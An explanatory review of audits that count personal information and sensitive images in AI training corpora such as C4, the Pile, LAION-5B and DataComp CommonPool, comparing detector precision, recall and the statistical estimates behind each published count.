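The two detectors' totals for email addresses are about 4% apart in both corpora. Their counts of card numbers and international bank account numbers differ widely, especially in the Pile, where the patterns flagged 26 times as many card numbers as Presidio and 215 times as many bank account numbers. Both detectors found more of nearly everything in the Pile than in C4, although the Pile has fewer documents. These counts alone can't show whether the Pile held more personal information or just more long numbers.

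### Checking 200 detections of each type

Subramani and colleagues checked whether detections in C4 were right by reading a random 200 of each type from each detector, 2,800 in all. They did this themselves because hiring crowdworkers would have exposed the information to more people.

They scored each detection in two ways. The first, which they call detection accuracy, measures how well the flagged words overlap with a real piece of personal information of any type. It is the number of words the two share, divided by the number of words in the stretch that covers both. If the text contains the name "Ana Maria Lopez" and the detector flags only "Maria Lopez", the score is two thirds. The second is precision, which also requires the right label. If a detector flags a full phone number as a Social Security number, the detection accuracy is 1, but the detection counts as an error for precision.

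Detection accuracy and precision differ most for numbers without a distinctive format. Presidio's Social Security detections had an average detection accuracy of 46.3% and a precision of zero, because many were mislabeled phone numbers or other personal information. For US bank account numbers, the two scores were 30% and 0.5%. Detection accuracy is therefore useful for masking everything the detector flags, where labels don't matter, but converting detections into a count of one type requires precision.

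Multiplying each C4 total by its precision gives these expected counts:

| Type | Presidio precision | Expected count | Pattern precision | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 52.0% | 751 million | – | – |
| Phone number | 95.5% | 18.7 million | 67.5% | 15.1 million |
| Email address | 99.0% | 9.0 million | 74.5% | 6.5 million |
| US bank account number | 0.5% | 36,000 | – | – |
| US Social Security number | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
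| IP address | 26.0% | 491,000 | 38.5% | 549,000 |
| Credit-card number | 2.5% | 1,500 | 0.5% | 1,700 |
| International bank account number | 98.5% | 4,700 | 7.5% | 4,000 |

The correction brings the detectors' counts much closer together. In C4, the patterns had flagged more than five times as many card numbers as Presidio and eleven times as many international bank account numbers, but the expected counts differ by less than a fifth.

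The small figures are still very uncertain, because a precision of 0.5% means one correct detection out of 200. For US bank account numbers, the Wilson interval based on that one correct detection runs from about 6,000 to 198,000. The estimate of zero Social Security numbers is no more certain, because by the rule of three, up to 1.5% of Presidio's 2.4 million detections could be real, or about 35,000 numbers. Subramani and colleagues think that C4 probably contains some.

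The patterns' email detections had a detection accuracy of 98.3% but a precision of 74.5%, which would mean that about a quarter were some other type of personal information. The paper doesn't explain this, and it isn't clear what else a string containing an @ sign could be. The 6.5 million figure is probably too low.

Presidio flagged about four names per document in C4, and about half were correct, which leaves roughly two per document. Many belong to historical figures, authors and politicians, and the count doesn't separate them from private individuals. None of the later audits below repeated this count, since they used only text patterns.

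Subramani and colleagues checked none of the Pile by hand and didn't calculate expected counts for it, but they expected the detectors to be about as accurate there. Later audits of the Pile contradict that expectation.

### The documents with the most detections

The 100 C4 documents with the most detections had between 999 and 6,888 each. Subramani and colleagues found that 31 of them were dumps of mobile numbers that also named people's phone companies. Eight were lists of US voters, from states including Florida and Michigan, with names, addresses and voter identification numbers. Another eight matched IP addresses to companies, five were family trees with years of birth and death, and five were logs of bank transactions that gave an account number but no name. The other 43 were false alarms, such as lists of book numbers, product codes and map coordinates.

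They conclude that more than half of these documents contained extensive personal information. A definition limited to living people would exclude the company IP addresses and many of the family trees, lowering the share to around 44%.

Even if each of the 31 phone dumps had 6,888 numbers, together they would account for only about 1% of the phone numbers that Presidio detected in C4. About 98% of documents with any detection had six or fewer. Deleting the worst documents would therefore remove some serious exposures but leave the overall count almost unchanged.

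Subramani and colleagues also checked how often Presidio found two types of information within 200 characters of each other, since a name near a phone number can show whose number it is. In C4, almost 2.5% of detections (about 37 million) had another type nearby, usually a name beside something else. In the Pile, the share was nearly 3.4% (about 116 million). These figures are not corrected for false detections, and because half of the detected names were wrong, many of the links must be wrong too.

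### Ten corpora compared

Later in 2023, Elazar and colleagues extended the method to ten corpora with a toolkit called WIMBD ("What's In My Big Data?"). They adapted the earlier patterns and added rules to reduce common errors, such as discarding a phone match if "ISBN" or "DOI" appeared within 50 characters. They ran these patterns over each corpus in full. To measure precision, they sampled 100,000 documents from each corpus and read 100 matches of each type, or all of them if there were fewer. In C4, 92 of 100 phone matches were correct, so they estimated that the corpus's 21.4 million matches included 19.7 million phone numbers.

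The table gives the expected counts, with precision in brackets.

| Corpus | Email addresses | Phone numbers | IP addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText (web pages) | 364,000 (99%) | 533,000 (87%) | 70,000 (54%) |
| C4 (web pages) | 7.6 million (99%) | 19.7 million (92%) | 796,000 (56%) |
| mC4-en (web pages) | 201 million (92%) | 4.07 billion (66%) | 97.9 million (44%) |
| OSCAR (web pages) | 62.8 million (100%) | 107 million (91%) | 3.2 million (43%) |
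| The Pile (mixed) | 19.9 million (43%) | 38.0 million (65%) | 4.1 million (48%) |
| RedPajama (mixed) | 35.2 million (100%) | 70.3 million (94%) | 1.1 million (30%) |
| S2ORC (research papers) | 630,000 (100%) | 1.5 million (100%) | 0 (none checked) |
| peS2o (research papers) | 418,000 (97%) | 227,000 (31%) | 0 (0%) |
| LAION-2B-en (image captions) | 636,000 (94%) | 1.0 million (7%) | 0 (0%) |
| The Stack (source code) | 4.3 million (53%) | 45.5 million (9%) | 4.5 million (55%) |

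For C4, these figures are consistent with the earlier ones. Across Presidio and the two sets of patterns, the expected counts range from 15.1 to 19.7 million for phone numbers, 6.5 to 9.0 million for email addresses, and 491,000 to 796,000 for IP addresses. This is not fully independent confirmation, because the two teams shared a member and used related patterns. But Presidio works differently enough that its agreement provides some evidence.

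Precision was much lower outside ordinary web text. In the Pile, the email pattern matched citation keys from research papers. In The Stack, the phone pattern produced 505 million matches, most of them ordinary ten-digit numbers. Elazar and colleagues read 100 of these matches and found nine correct, which implies that The Stack contains between 24 and 82 million phone numbers.

Some of the precision figures rest on even less evidence. The 100% for phone numbers in S2ORC comes from a single match. The patterns found about 1.47 million phone matches in S2ORC's 11.2 million documents, so 100,000 random documents should contain about 13,000 on average, but Elazar and colleagues found only one in their sample of that size. Either a few documents contain nearly all the matches, or the sample was not representative. The peS2o sample has a similar discrepancy, with 13 phone matches instead of the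 expected 9,000 or so.

Elazar and colleagues also published counts relative to corpus size, but three rows of that table are wrong because the counts for C4, mC4-en and OSCAR were each divided by the token total (the number of words and punctuation marks) of another of the three. With the right totals, mC4-en has about 1,500 phone numbers per million tokens, OSCAR 225, the Pile 133 and C4 128, compared with about 7 for C4 in the published table. The conclusion that mC4-en contains the most personal information for its size still holds.

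### The stratified audit of the Pile

The 2026 study of the Pile by Subramani, Ghate and Diab, which also tested what models memorise, began by building better detectors. Their suite, R&R ("regexes and rules"), covers email addresses, IP addresses, and US and Canadian phone numbers, including those written with the country code +1, which WIMBD's pattern can't match.

They ran R&R and WIMBD over the whole Pile and hand-checked 250 detections of each type from each system, 1,750 in total. They stratified the sample by kind of source (academic, dialogue, internet, prose and miscellaneous). R&R had higher precision in 17 of the 20 combinations of detection type and source. The overall improvement was statistically significant for email addresses and both kinds of phone number, but not for IP addresses.

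| Type | R&R detections | Correct out of 250 | Expected count | Expected count ÷ detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 16,389,977 | 214 | 12,623,478 | 77.0% |
| IP address | 7,801,628 | 127 | 4,411,309 | 56.5% |
| Phone number | 1,275,862 | 61 | 278,332 | 21.8% |
| Phone number with +1 | 172,326 | 81 | 28,987 | 16.8% |

The paper reports its memorisation results as percentages of the correct detections, so the numbers of correct detections can be calculated from them. These numbers add up to the 483 instances the team tested for memorisation.

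The last column shows the precision implied by the expected counts. It differs from the plain share of correct detections, which for email addresses is 214 out of 250, or 85.6%. This is probably because the team weighted each stratum by its number of detections, which is correct for a stratified estimate. If so, the strata with more errors contain a larger share of the email detections than of the 250 readings. The weighting matters most for phone numbers with +1, where the plain share of 32.4% would have given about 56,000 numbers, nearly twice the published figure.

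### 38 million phone numbers or 278,000

The two audits of the Pile report fairly similar counts for two types of information and very different counts for the third. The table shows all the available figures for the Pile, in millions.

| | Email addresses | IP addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio, detections | 13.3 | 15.0 | 23.2 |
| First patterns (2023), detections | 13.8 | 9.3 | 74.4 |
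| WIMBD (2023), detections | 46.2 | 8.5 | 58.5 |
| WIMBD (2023), expected count | 19.9 | 4.1 | 38.0 |
| R&R (2026), detections | 16.4 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| R&R (2026), expected count | 12.6 | 4.4 | 0.28 |

The expected counts of IP addresses are within 10% of each other, and those of email addresses differ by a factor of 1.6, but those of phone numbers differ by a factor of 137. The counts for the first two types match too closely for the teams to have used very different versions of the Pile. Adding the phone numbers with +1 makes little difference, raising the R&R count only to 307,000.

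The explanation may lie in the patterns. The R&R pattern requires that no digit follows the phone number, so it can't match the first ten digits of a longer product code. R&R then discards a match if the 20 characters before it contain any of 22 terms such as "patent", "case" or "tracking", or if the 50 characters before it contain almost no letters. It also checks that the area code and the next three digits are valid in North America, and removes placeholders such as 123-456-7890.

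These rules explain why R&R flags 98% fewer strings than WIMBD, but not the gap between the expected counts, because multiplying by precision should already have removed WIMBD's false matches. If both precision figures were right, R&R would have to discard more than 99% of the real phone numbers that WIMBD finds.

The filtering certainly discards some phone numbers. A column of bare numbers would fail the test for letters. The list of terms includes "pin", and if the rule also matches parts of words, a number after "shipping" would be lost. But most phone numbers on web pages have a valid area code and ordinary words in front of them, so such rules seem unlikely to remove 99 in 100.

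The better-supported explanation is that WIMBD's precision on the Pile was far below 65%. When Subramani, Ghate and Diab checked WIMBD's phone detections on the Pile, they found a precision of nearly zero. A precision of 0.5% would reduce WIMBD's 58.5 million matches to about 290,000 phone numbers, almost exactly the R&R figure. The dispute is therefore mostly about the precision of WIMBD's phone detector on the Pile.

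That difference is too large to be due to chance. With 65 correct matches out of 100, the 95% interval for WIMBD's count runs from about 32 to 43 million. Stratified sampling can't account for it either. For the overall precision to be 65%, at least one of the five strata would need a precision of 65% or more. If each stratum made up a fifth of the readings, that stratum alone would have brought the unweighted average to at least 13%.

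The teams may have defined a correct match differently. Elazar and colleagues accepted any match they could reasonably infer was a phone number, including the numbers of government offices and other organisations. Subramani, Ghate and Diab don't publish their definition. Accepting only private individuals' phone numbers would have lowered their precision, but the same rule would have excluded many email addresses, and they judged most email matches correct.

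Elazar and colleagues may also have judged the matches leniently. Subramani, Ghate and Diab point out that 2147483647, the largest value of a common integer type in programming, looks like a Dallas phone number because 214 is a Dallas area code. A reader who saw little of the surrounding text might accept it as one. However, Elazar and colleagues did catch at least one such error in the Pile, a ten-digit value from a discussion of program code, so they weren't accepting every ten-digit number.

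The remaining possible explanation is an unrepresentative sample. The Pile's sources differ greatly, and if the 100,000 documents came mostly from its web pages, the measured precision would be far higher than the precision across the whole corpus. The odd results for S2ORC and peS2o make this more plausible, but neither paper gives enough information to confirm it. Subramani, Ghate and Diab don't discuss the earlier figure of 38 million. They also don't report how many phone numbers WIMBD flagged when they reran it, which would have shown whether they had reproduced the original detector exactly.

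The Pile probably contains more than 278,000 phone numbers, though almost certainly far fewer than 38 million. Elazar and colleagues found that about half of OpenWebText's documents also appear word for word in the Pile. If those documents are typical of OpenWebText, they contain about 266,000 phone numbers, which would leave almost none for the rest of the Pile. But the Pile's largest source, about 18% of the total, is text from Common Crawl, and at the rates found in OpenWebText and C4, that text alone would contain between 3.5 and 6.6 million phone numbers. This estimate relies on WIMBD's precision on web pages, which the agreement with Presidio on C4 supports. It also assumes that the Pile's web text resembles those two corpora, which might not hold if its builders removed more page footers and contact details. The true figure seems more likely to be in the low millions than close to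 either published count.

### What the detectors missed

Like the two studies from 2023, the 2026 audit didn't measure recall. Subramani, Ghate and Diab explain that labelling whole documents would require many annotators and reveal personal information to all of them. But comparing detectors on precision alone favours the more cautious one. Each rule that R&R adds can raise its precision, but the results don't count any real phone numbers the rule discards.

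Results from other kinds of text suggest that recall is high for items in a standard format. On labelled benchmarks, the four detectors that Hsu and Berlin compared found at least 99% of email addresses and between 86% and nearly 100% of phone numbers. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared four detectors with hand labels on 1,773 scanned documents. Presidio found the Social Security numbers in 97% of the documents that had them, while Microsoft Azure's detector found them in 70%. But a detector with high recall can still be useless for counting if most of its detections are false. On C4, all 200 of Presidio's Social Security detections that Subramani and colleagues read were wrong.

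Recall falls when people write email addresses and phone numbers in unusual ways. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) examined anonymised Google search data. The anonymisation process had suppressed rare, well-formed email addresses but missed many malformed ones, and it often missed phone numbers because people had split the digits into irregular groups. Web pages contain similar cases, such as email addresses written with "at" instead of @ to deter spammers.

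*Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) studied the Slovak part of FineWeb2, whose builders had replaced email addresses with placeholders. The placeholders appeared in 3.74% of sampled documents and surviving addresses in 0.009%, which suggests that the masking missed few addresses. However, if the search for surviving addresses, like the masking, recognized only standard formats, both figures would exclude disguised addresses.

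The phone number counts also miss most British and French numbers, because the text patterns in all three audits look for ten digits in the North American arrangement. To reduce false positives, *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) accepted only numbers that begin with a plus sign and a country code. Applied to the Pile, that rule would keep less than a tenth of the North American numbers in R&R's expected counts.

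Two expected counts are therefore comparable only if the detectors miss about the same share. The fall from 38 million to 278,000 is not evidence that the Pile became cleaner.

Measuring recall for phone numbers and email addresses would be much easier than for rare sensitive information. If C4's 19.7 million phone numbers were spread one to a document, about 5% of its documents would contain one, and a few thousand random documents would be enough for a usable estimate. Settling the dispute over how many phone numbers the Pile contains might take even less reading. A thousand random documents would contain about 180 phone numbers on average if the total were 38 million, about 24 if it were 5 million, and one or two if it were 278,000. The median document in the Pile has only 361 tokens, so one person could read most of the sample in a few days, though a few long lists of phone numbers could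 distort the result.

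## Faces, children and sexual images in image datasets before 2025

A photograph can identify someone without containing any text, so audits of image datasets have mostly counted faces. Two early counts concern ImageNet, a collection of categorized photographs that researchers have long used to train and compare image-recognition models. Only three of the 1,000 categories in its most widely used version are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), but people also appear in many photographs in the other categories, for example sitting on chairs or walking dogs.

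### Counting faces in ImageNet

In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) ran InsightFace, a free face-analysis toolkit, on ImageNet's 1.33 million training and validation photographs. It detected 101,070 people in 83,436 photographs, or 6.3% of the total. A second model, DEX, detected 132,201 people in the training photographs alone. The prevalence of 7.6 to 10.3% that Prabhu and Birhane report is the number of people detected divided by the number of photographs, not the share of photographs that contain people.

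Nobody checked these counts by hand. The two models' counts had a correlation of 0.97 across the 1,000 categories, which Prabhu and Birhane took as support for the counts. But the correlation would be just as high if both models missed most of the faces, as long as they missed a similar share in each category.

*A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) combined automatic face detection with human checking. The researchers first ran Amazon's Rekognition on 1,431,093 ImageNet photographs, which took less than a day and cost under $1,500. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site, then corrected the boxes drawn around detected faces by moving, deleting or adding them. Each batch of 50 included three photographs with deliberately wrong boxes, and a worker who failed to fix two of them had to start the batch again.

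Yang and colleagues found 562,626 faces in 243,198 photographs, or 17% of the total. If faces are equally common in the photographs that Prabhu and Birhane examined, InsightFace found at most 37% of the photographs with faces and at most 19% of the faces. Yang and colleagues chose Rekognition partly because it was better at finding small faces and several faces in one photograph, which are probably the ones InsightFace missed. Hong and colleagues estimate that face blurring in CommonPool, a web corpus, also missed at least 100 million images of real faces.

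To test the human checking, two graduate students inspected 1,000 photographs from 20 categories where they expected the detector to do badly.

| | Detector alone | After crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 110 | 25 |
| Missed faces | 43 | 19 |

Most of the false alarms were animal faces, including 32 in the 50 gorilla photographs. The workers removed 77% of the false alarms but corrected only 56% of the misses, perhaps because a wrong box is easier to notice than a missing one. Since the students picked difficult categories, these error rates are probably much higher than those for ImageNet as a whole and can't be used to correct the total.

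The share of photographs with faces ranged from 97.5% in the bridegroom category to 0.1% in the category for rock beauties, a kind of fish. In 106 categories, more than half of the photographs contained a face. An auditor who sampled a few categories and scaled up the result could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate the share for the whole dataset.

Yang and colleagues also measured how blurring faces affects accuracy. They trained 15 image-recognition networks on the original photographs and again on blurred ones. On average, blurring lowered top-one accuracy (how often the network's first guess was right) by 0.7 percentage points and top-five accuracy (how often the right answer was among its top five guesses) by 0.4 points. The losses were much larger for objects that people hold or wear close to their faces. Top-five accuracy fell by nearly nine points for both masks and harmonicas.

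### Sexual images and children in ImageNet

Prabhu and Birhane also looked for voyeuristic and pornographic photographs in ImageNet. They ran a classifier for sexual images over the dataset and averaged its scores by category. The highest averages were for bikinis, two kinds of one-piece swimsuit, miniskirts and bras. Five volunteers then labeled the photographs in these categories by hand, about 7,000 in all.

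The volunteers agreed unanimously on 61 photographs, though the summary card in the same paper lists 62. The 61 included photographs taken up women's skirts, and 24 voyeuristic beach photographs from the bikini category alone. They make up about 0.9% of the shortlist, but that rate is not a sound estimate for all of ImageNet, because Prabhu and Birhane had chosen the categories with the highest scores. The count is better read as a minimum, because the volunteers would not have seen most of the explicit photographs in other categories and the requirement for unanimity excluded doubtful cases.

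Prabhu and Birhane found infants or older children in at least 30 of the 1,000 categories, and infants were very common in some, such as cradles and bibs. This count of categories doesn't give the number of children, which would have required someone to go through the photographs.

They also tested whether strangers could identify the people in the photographs, and found it easy to do with commercial reverse image search. The people identified were mostly women and included teachers and medical professionals. The number of matches was withheld because publishing it might have drawn attention to the victims. The ease of identification is a reason to treat faces as personal information even when the caption has no name.

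The same paper led to the withdrawal of another dataset, Tiny Images, which had 79 million images. Its builders had estimated that 23% of them, about 18 million, contained people. Prabhu and Birhane found racist slurs among its category names. According to *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020), the curators said the dataset was too large, and its images too small at 32 by 32 pixels, to check by eye.

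### LAION-400M

LAION, a German non-profit, compiles lists of links to images on the web, with their captions. It takes them from Common Crawl and uses a model to discard pairs in which the caption doesn't match the image. LAION-400M, released in 2021, has 413.9 million pairs, and LAION says its successor, LAION-5B, has more than 5.85 billion. Developers used parts of LAION-5B to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

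Soon after LAION-400M appeared, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, typed ordinary words into its search page. Words such as "mummy" and "aunty" returned pornographic images, and some of the results depicted rape. The searches showed that the corpus contained such images but not how common they were, because a search engine returns what its model ranks highest. They recognised this problem and tried to estimate the frequency another way.

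They downloaded all the captions and selected those containing one of three words. They then counted how many of these entries had any of seven terms, such as "porn" or "adult", in the caption or the link.

| Word in caption | Entries | With a listed term | Of these, marked explicit by LAION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 164 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 273 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 918 |

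LAION had run its own classifier over the images and announced that less than 1% were explicit. In the last column, the classifier marked only 5% of the entries with a listed term as explicit and 59% as unlikely to be explicit. Birhane and her co-authors concluded that LAION's labels were unreliable.

These counts are weak evidence for the conclusion, though it may be right. One of the seven terms was "hot", and a simple text search for it would also match "hotel", "screenshot" and "photo", which often appears in the web addresses of images. The reported 34% could include many harmless entries that LAION's classifier had labelled correctly. Reading 200 of the matches would have shown how many were false. The three words were also chosen because searches for them returned pornography, so the percentages wouldn't apply to the rest of the corpus even if every match were correct.

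A later audit used a much better sample but had no human check either. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, drew 3.2 million random captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. A language classifier flagged about 0.6% of the first sample and 0.7% of the second as hateful. They report that the rate of hateful, targeted or aggressive text was nearly 12% higher in the larger corpus, possibly because LAION had relaxed its test of whether captions match images. They also found that removing entries with explicit images left some hateful captions in place.

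The samples are so large that the Wilson intervals are very narrow, so chance can't explain the difference, but the classifier's errors could. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless captions in both corpora, the true share of hateful captions would be about twice as high in the larger corpus. If its false-positive rate was 0.1 percentage points higher on the larger corpus, there might have been no increase. Without hand-labelled captions, nobody can tell which is closer to the truth.

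The available count of faces in LAION-400M comes from a team that was collecting training data for a face model. The team detected 50 million faces in 2022, according to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which automatically labels the people in the entire corpus. That is about 12 faces per 100 images, compared with 39 in Yang and colleagues' count of ImageNet. The LAION figure is probably too low, because a team gathering faces for training has little reason to look for small or unclear ones.

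### Hash matching

Audits for child sexual abuse material need a different method, because in most countries researchers may not lawfully look at it. Hash matching lets them check for known images without viewing them. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of abuse images they have already identified, and a program checks whether a new image's hash is on the list.

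A cryptographic hash identifies only exact copies of a file, because changing a single pixel gives a completely different value. A perceptual hash depends on how the image looks, so similar images get similar values, as Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* explains. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the best-known perceptual hashing system, can recognise a resized copy but occasionally produces a false match.

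Both kinds have much higher precision than the detectors described so far. Their recall is limited because an image that no organisation has identified isn't on any list, and no adjustment to the program can fix that.

### The Stanford audit of LAION-5B

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studies the misuse of technology, was the first to systematically search LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The search, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), combined hash matching with classifiers. Until then there had only been anecdotes, as Thiel explained in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

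Thiel used PhotoDNA, which compares images with known abuse material. Thiel's access allowed about five checks a second, so checking all 5.85 billion entries would have taken 37 years. Thiel therefore started with the entries that a classifier had scored as most likely to be sexually explicit. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who may lawfully view such images, checked the PhotoDNA matches and removed errors. The confirmed cases helped Thiel choose several hundred thousand more candidates.

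Two further methods added to the total. A classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn flagged possible abuse images that PhotoDNA hadn't matched, and the Canadian centre examined the highest-scoring ones. The American National Center for Missing and Exploited Children supplied cryptographic hashes that identified exact copies. The Stanford researchers viewed none of the abuse images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

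The search found 3,226 suspected images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to the AI Incident Database's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023). The 31% confirmed does not measure the search's precision, because the Canadian centre confirmed matches only where it could. An unconfirmed image may be real abuse material whose link has died, or may show someone whose age is unclear.

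Thiel calls the result a significant undercount, for four reasons:

- The lists of known images are incomplete.
- Many of the images were no longer online.
- The original images that LAION had processed were not available.
- The classifiers that chose the candidates make mistakes, and an image they passed over might never have reached the hash check.

About 30% of the links that Thiel checked were dead. If abuse images had disappeared at the same rate, there would originally have been about 4,600 suspected images rather than 3,226. Thiel expects they disappeared faster, since websites and police try to remove them, and guesses that the true total was two to five times what the search found. This guess is not based on a calculation. Only the 1,008 confirmed images are a strict lower bound, because some of the others might be false matches.

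A model trained in 2022 may have learned from images that were no longer online when Thiel checked. Thiel scanned only LAION-5B, and Fortune (2023) pointed out that other public datasets may contain such images too.

### The withdrawal and Re-LAION-5B

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion image-text pairs. LAION (2024) says it matched the corpus against 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and against 3,114 from Thiel. LAION already had cryptographic hashes of the images, so it could check them without opening any links.

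| Source of the hashes | Matching links |
|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 18 |
| Thiel | 1,714 |
| All three, without duplicates | 2,236 |

LAION removed all 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported as confirmed. It also removed tens of millions of other entries so that comparing the old and new versions wouldn't reveal the illegal links.

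LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound. It argues that many of the links must be dead, because the organisations that hold the hashes also work to get the images taken down. It concludes that there were one or two thousand links to suspected abuse material "and not larger", and that claims of many thousands are refuted.

The figure can be an upper bound only for working links to exact copies of images already on the lists, not for altered copies or images that nobody had reported. LAION's results also show that the lists were far from complete. The two child-protection organisations' 16.2 million hashes matched at most 1,147 links, so at least 1,089 of the 2,236 were found only through Thiel's much shorter list. Exact matching may also have missed many images. At least 1,400 of Thiel's 3,114 hashes matched nothing. If all 3,114 came from images Thiel had found in LAION-5B, the method failed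 for about 45% of them, perhaps because websites had recompressed the files since LAION calculated its hashes.

The overlap between the lists allows a rough estimate of the total by capture-recapture, the method biologists use to estimate a lake's fish population from how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. About 625 of the 1,147 links matched by the child-protection organisations' hashes, or 54%, were also on Thiel's list. If Thiel's list covered the same share of all such links, its 1,714 links would be 54% of a total of roughly 3,150.

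This estimate is probably too low for the images concerned, because the lists weren't independent. Thiel had relied on the Canadian centre and on hash matching, which makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance. But some of Thiel's hashes may belong to images that were never confirmed, which would push the estimate up. The estimate is best taken as a sign that there were more images than the 2,236 links. A total of several thousand fits the evidence from both Thiel and LAION.

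### Children identified by Human Rights Watch

Most photographs of children in a web corpus are legal, and hash lists don't include them. Human Rights Watch (2024) searched a small part of LAION-5B by hand and found photographs of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children. Some came with information that made the children easy to trace. The organisation was concerned that people had used models trained on such photographs to make sexual images of other children.

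The search covered less than 0.0001% of LAION-5B, or fewer than 5,850 entries. The researchers looked for children from particular countries and did not draw entries at random, so scaling up the 720 children they found, to at least 720 million in the whole corpus, would not give a valid estimate. For the same reason, the similar totals for Australia and Brazil don't show that children from the two countries are equally common in the corpus.

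The hand search still established that at least 720 identifiable children were in the corpus. The person who found them could also see how much the captions revealed, which a face detector can't judge. The search gave LAION specific links to remove, and Human Rights Watch confirmed that the photographs it had reported to LAION were missing from the new version of the dataset.

LAION reported different numbers for the same findings. It received 399 links from Human Rights Watch and found that many contained no sensitive information, but removed every match as a precaution. One photograph can show several children, which may explain part of the difference between 399 links and 720 children. LAION may also have applied a different test from Human Rights Watch, since it looked for sensitive information and may not have counted a recognisable face alone.

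### What the designs can estimate

The audits fall into four designs, whose results can't be compared directly.

| Design | Example | How the number relates to the true total |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | Human Rights Watch's hand search | A minimum, usually far too low |
| Hash match with outside confirmation | Thiel's 1,008 images | A minimum, limited to known or suspected material that is still online |
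| Classifier count | InsightFace on ImageNet; hateful captions in LAION | Too high or too low, depending on the classifier's errors |
| Detector plus human check | Yang and colleagues' face count | Close, if people also look for what the detector missed |

Yang and colleagues' workers saw photographs both with and without detected faces, so they could add faces the detector had missed. Prabhu and Birhane's volunteers saw only a shortlist. Checking every photograph was affordable for a dataset of 1.4 million, but LAION-5B is about 4,000 times larger, so the check would have to be done on a sample.

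None of these audits had people check a random sample of images from a web corpus. This would not have been difficult to do for images of children. If 1% of the images in LAION-5B showed a recognisable child, a random sample of 5,000 would contain about 50, and the estimate would have a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. Random sampling is impractical for abuse images, even where it is legal. Thiel's 3,226 suspected images amount to one in 1.8 million entries, so a sample of 5,000 would have about a 0.3% chance of including one.

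## The 2025 audit of DataComp CommonPool

Hong and colleagues began with a random sample, unlike Thiel and Human Rights Watch in their searches of LAION-5B. In April 2025, Hong's team downloaded the smallest version of DataComp CommonPool, which has 12.8 million image-text pairs. The curators, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), explain in *DataComp* that this version is a random 0.1% of the full corpus, so each item found in it represents about 1,000 there.

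The audit first appeared in June 2025, and the ACM, a society for computing researchers, published a revised version in 2026. The figures below come from the revised version unless attributed to the first.

### How the search worked

Much of the personal information in an image corpus is text that appears in images such as scanned documents and screenshots. To choose a program to read this text, Hong and colleagues transcribed the text in 100 random images by hand and tested four free programs against their transcriptions. The best, PaddleOCR, recovered 68% of the words, and 57% of the words in its output were correct. The runner-up recovered 47% of the words.

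They then ran Presidio over the captions and the text PaddleOCR had extracted. The table shows how many of the 12.8 million samples Presidio flagged for some of the main types.

| Type | In captions | In text inside images |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 1,300,000 | 3,300,000 |
| Address | 370,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Demographic term | 86,000 | 240,000 |
| Email address | 16,000 | 3,000 |
| Medical term | 8,900 | 8,200 |
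| Government identity number | 4,100 | 2,800 |
| Financial identity number | 1,800 | 1,200 |

Hong and colleagues looked at these detections and found that many were false. They did not measure Presidio's precision, so the table can't be converted into expected counts. Text inside images produced more names than the captions did but far fewer email addresses, probably because one misread character can keep an address from being detected.

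Hong and colleagues used Presidio and keyword searches to find candidates, then checked them manually and counted only the ones they could confirm. This removes false positives but doesn't recover items the searches missed, so they describe their totals as lower bounds.

### Résumés

The most detailed count is of résumés, including CVs and cover letters. Hong and colleagues searched the extracted text for words such as "resume", "curriculum vitae" and "cover letter", excluded images with filler text, and then narrowed down the matches.

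| Stage | Images |
|---|---|
| Text matches the search | 3,770 |
| Image available to check | 3,634 |
| Legible document, not obviously fake | 805 |
| Matched to a person with a public online presence | 168 |

In the last stage, the researchers looked for a LinkedIn profile, Facebook page or news article about someone with the same name. A match had to share at least three details with the résumé, such as a middle name, a job title and a city.

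Some of the other 637 documents must be templates with invented people, and others must belong to real people who have no public profile. Scaling up all 805 gives about 750,000 to 860,000 documents. The number of real people's résumés this search could find is therefore probably between 168,000 and 805,000, and the published estimate uses the strictest definition.

The published range of 136,000 to 200,000 résumés can be approximated from the sample count. When a large random sample contains x rare items, the standard error of the count is about √x. For 168 résumés that is 13.0, so a simple 95% interval is 168 plus or minus 25.4. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 142,600 to 193,400.

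The published range is wider because of a Bonferroni correction. A 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time, so publishing several raises the chance that at least one is wrong. The correction divides the 5% among the intervals. The revised paper contains three, so each may miss only 1.67% of the time, and its half-width grows from 1.96 to 2.394 standard errors. This multiplier reproduces all three published intervals if the ends are rounded outwards.

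| | Found | Point estimate | Plain 95% interval | With Bonferroni correction | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés | 168 in 12.8 million | 168,000 | 142,600–193,400 | 137,000–199,000 | 136,000–200,000 |
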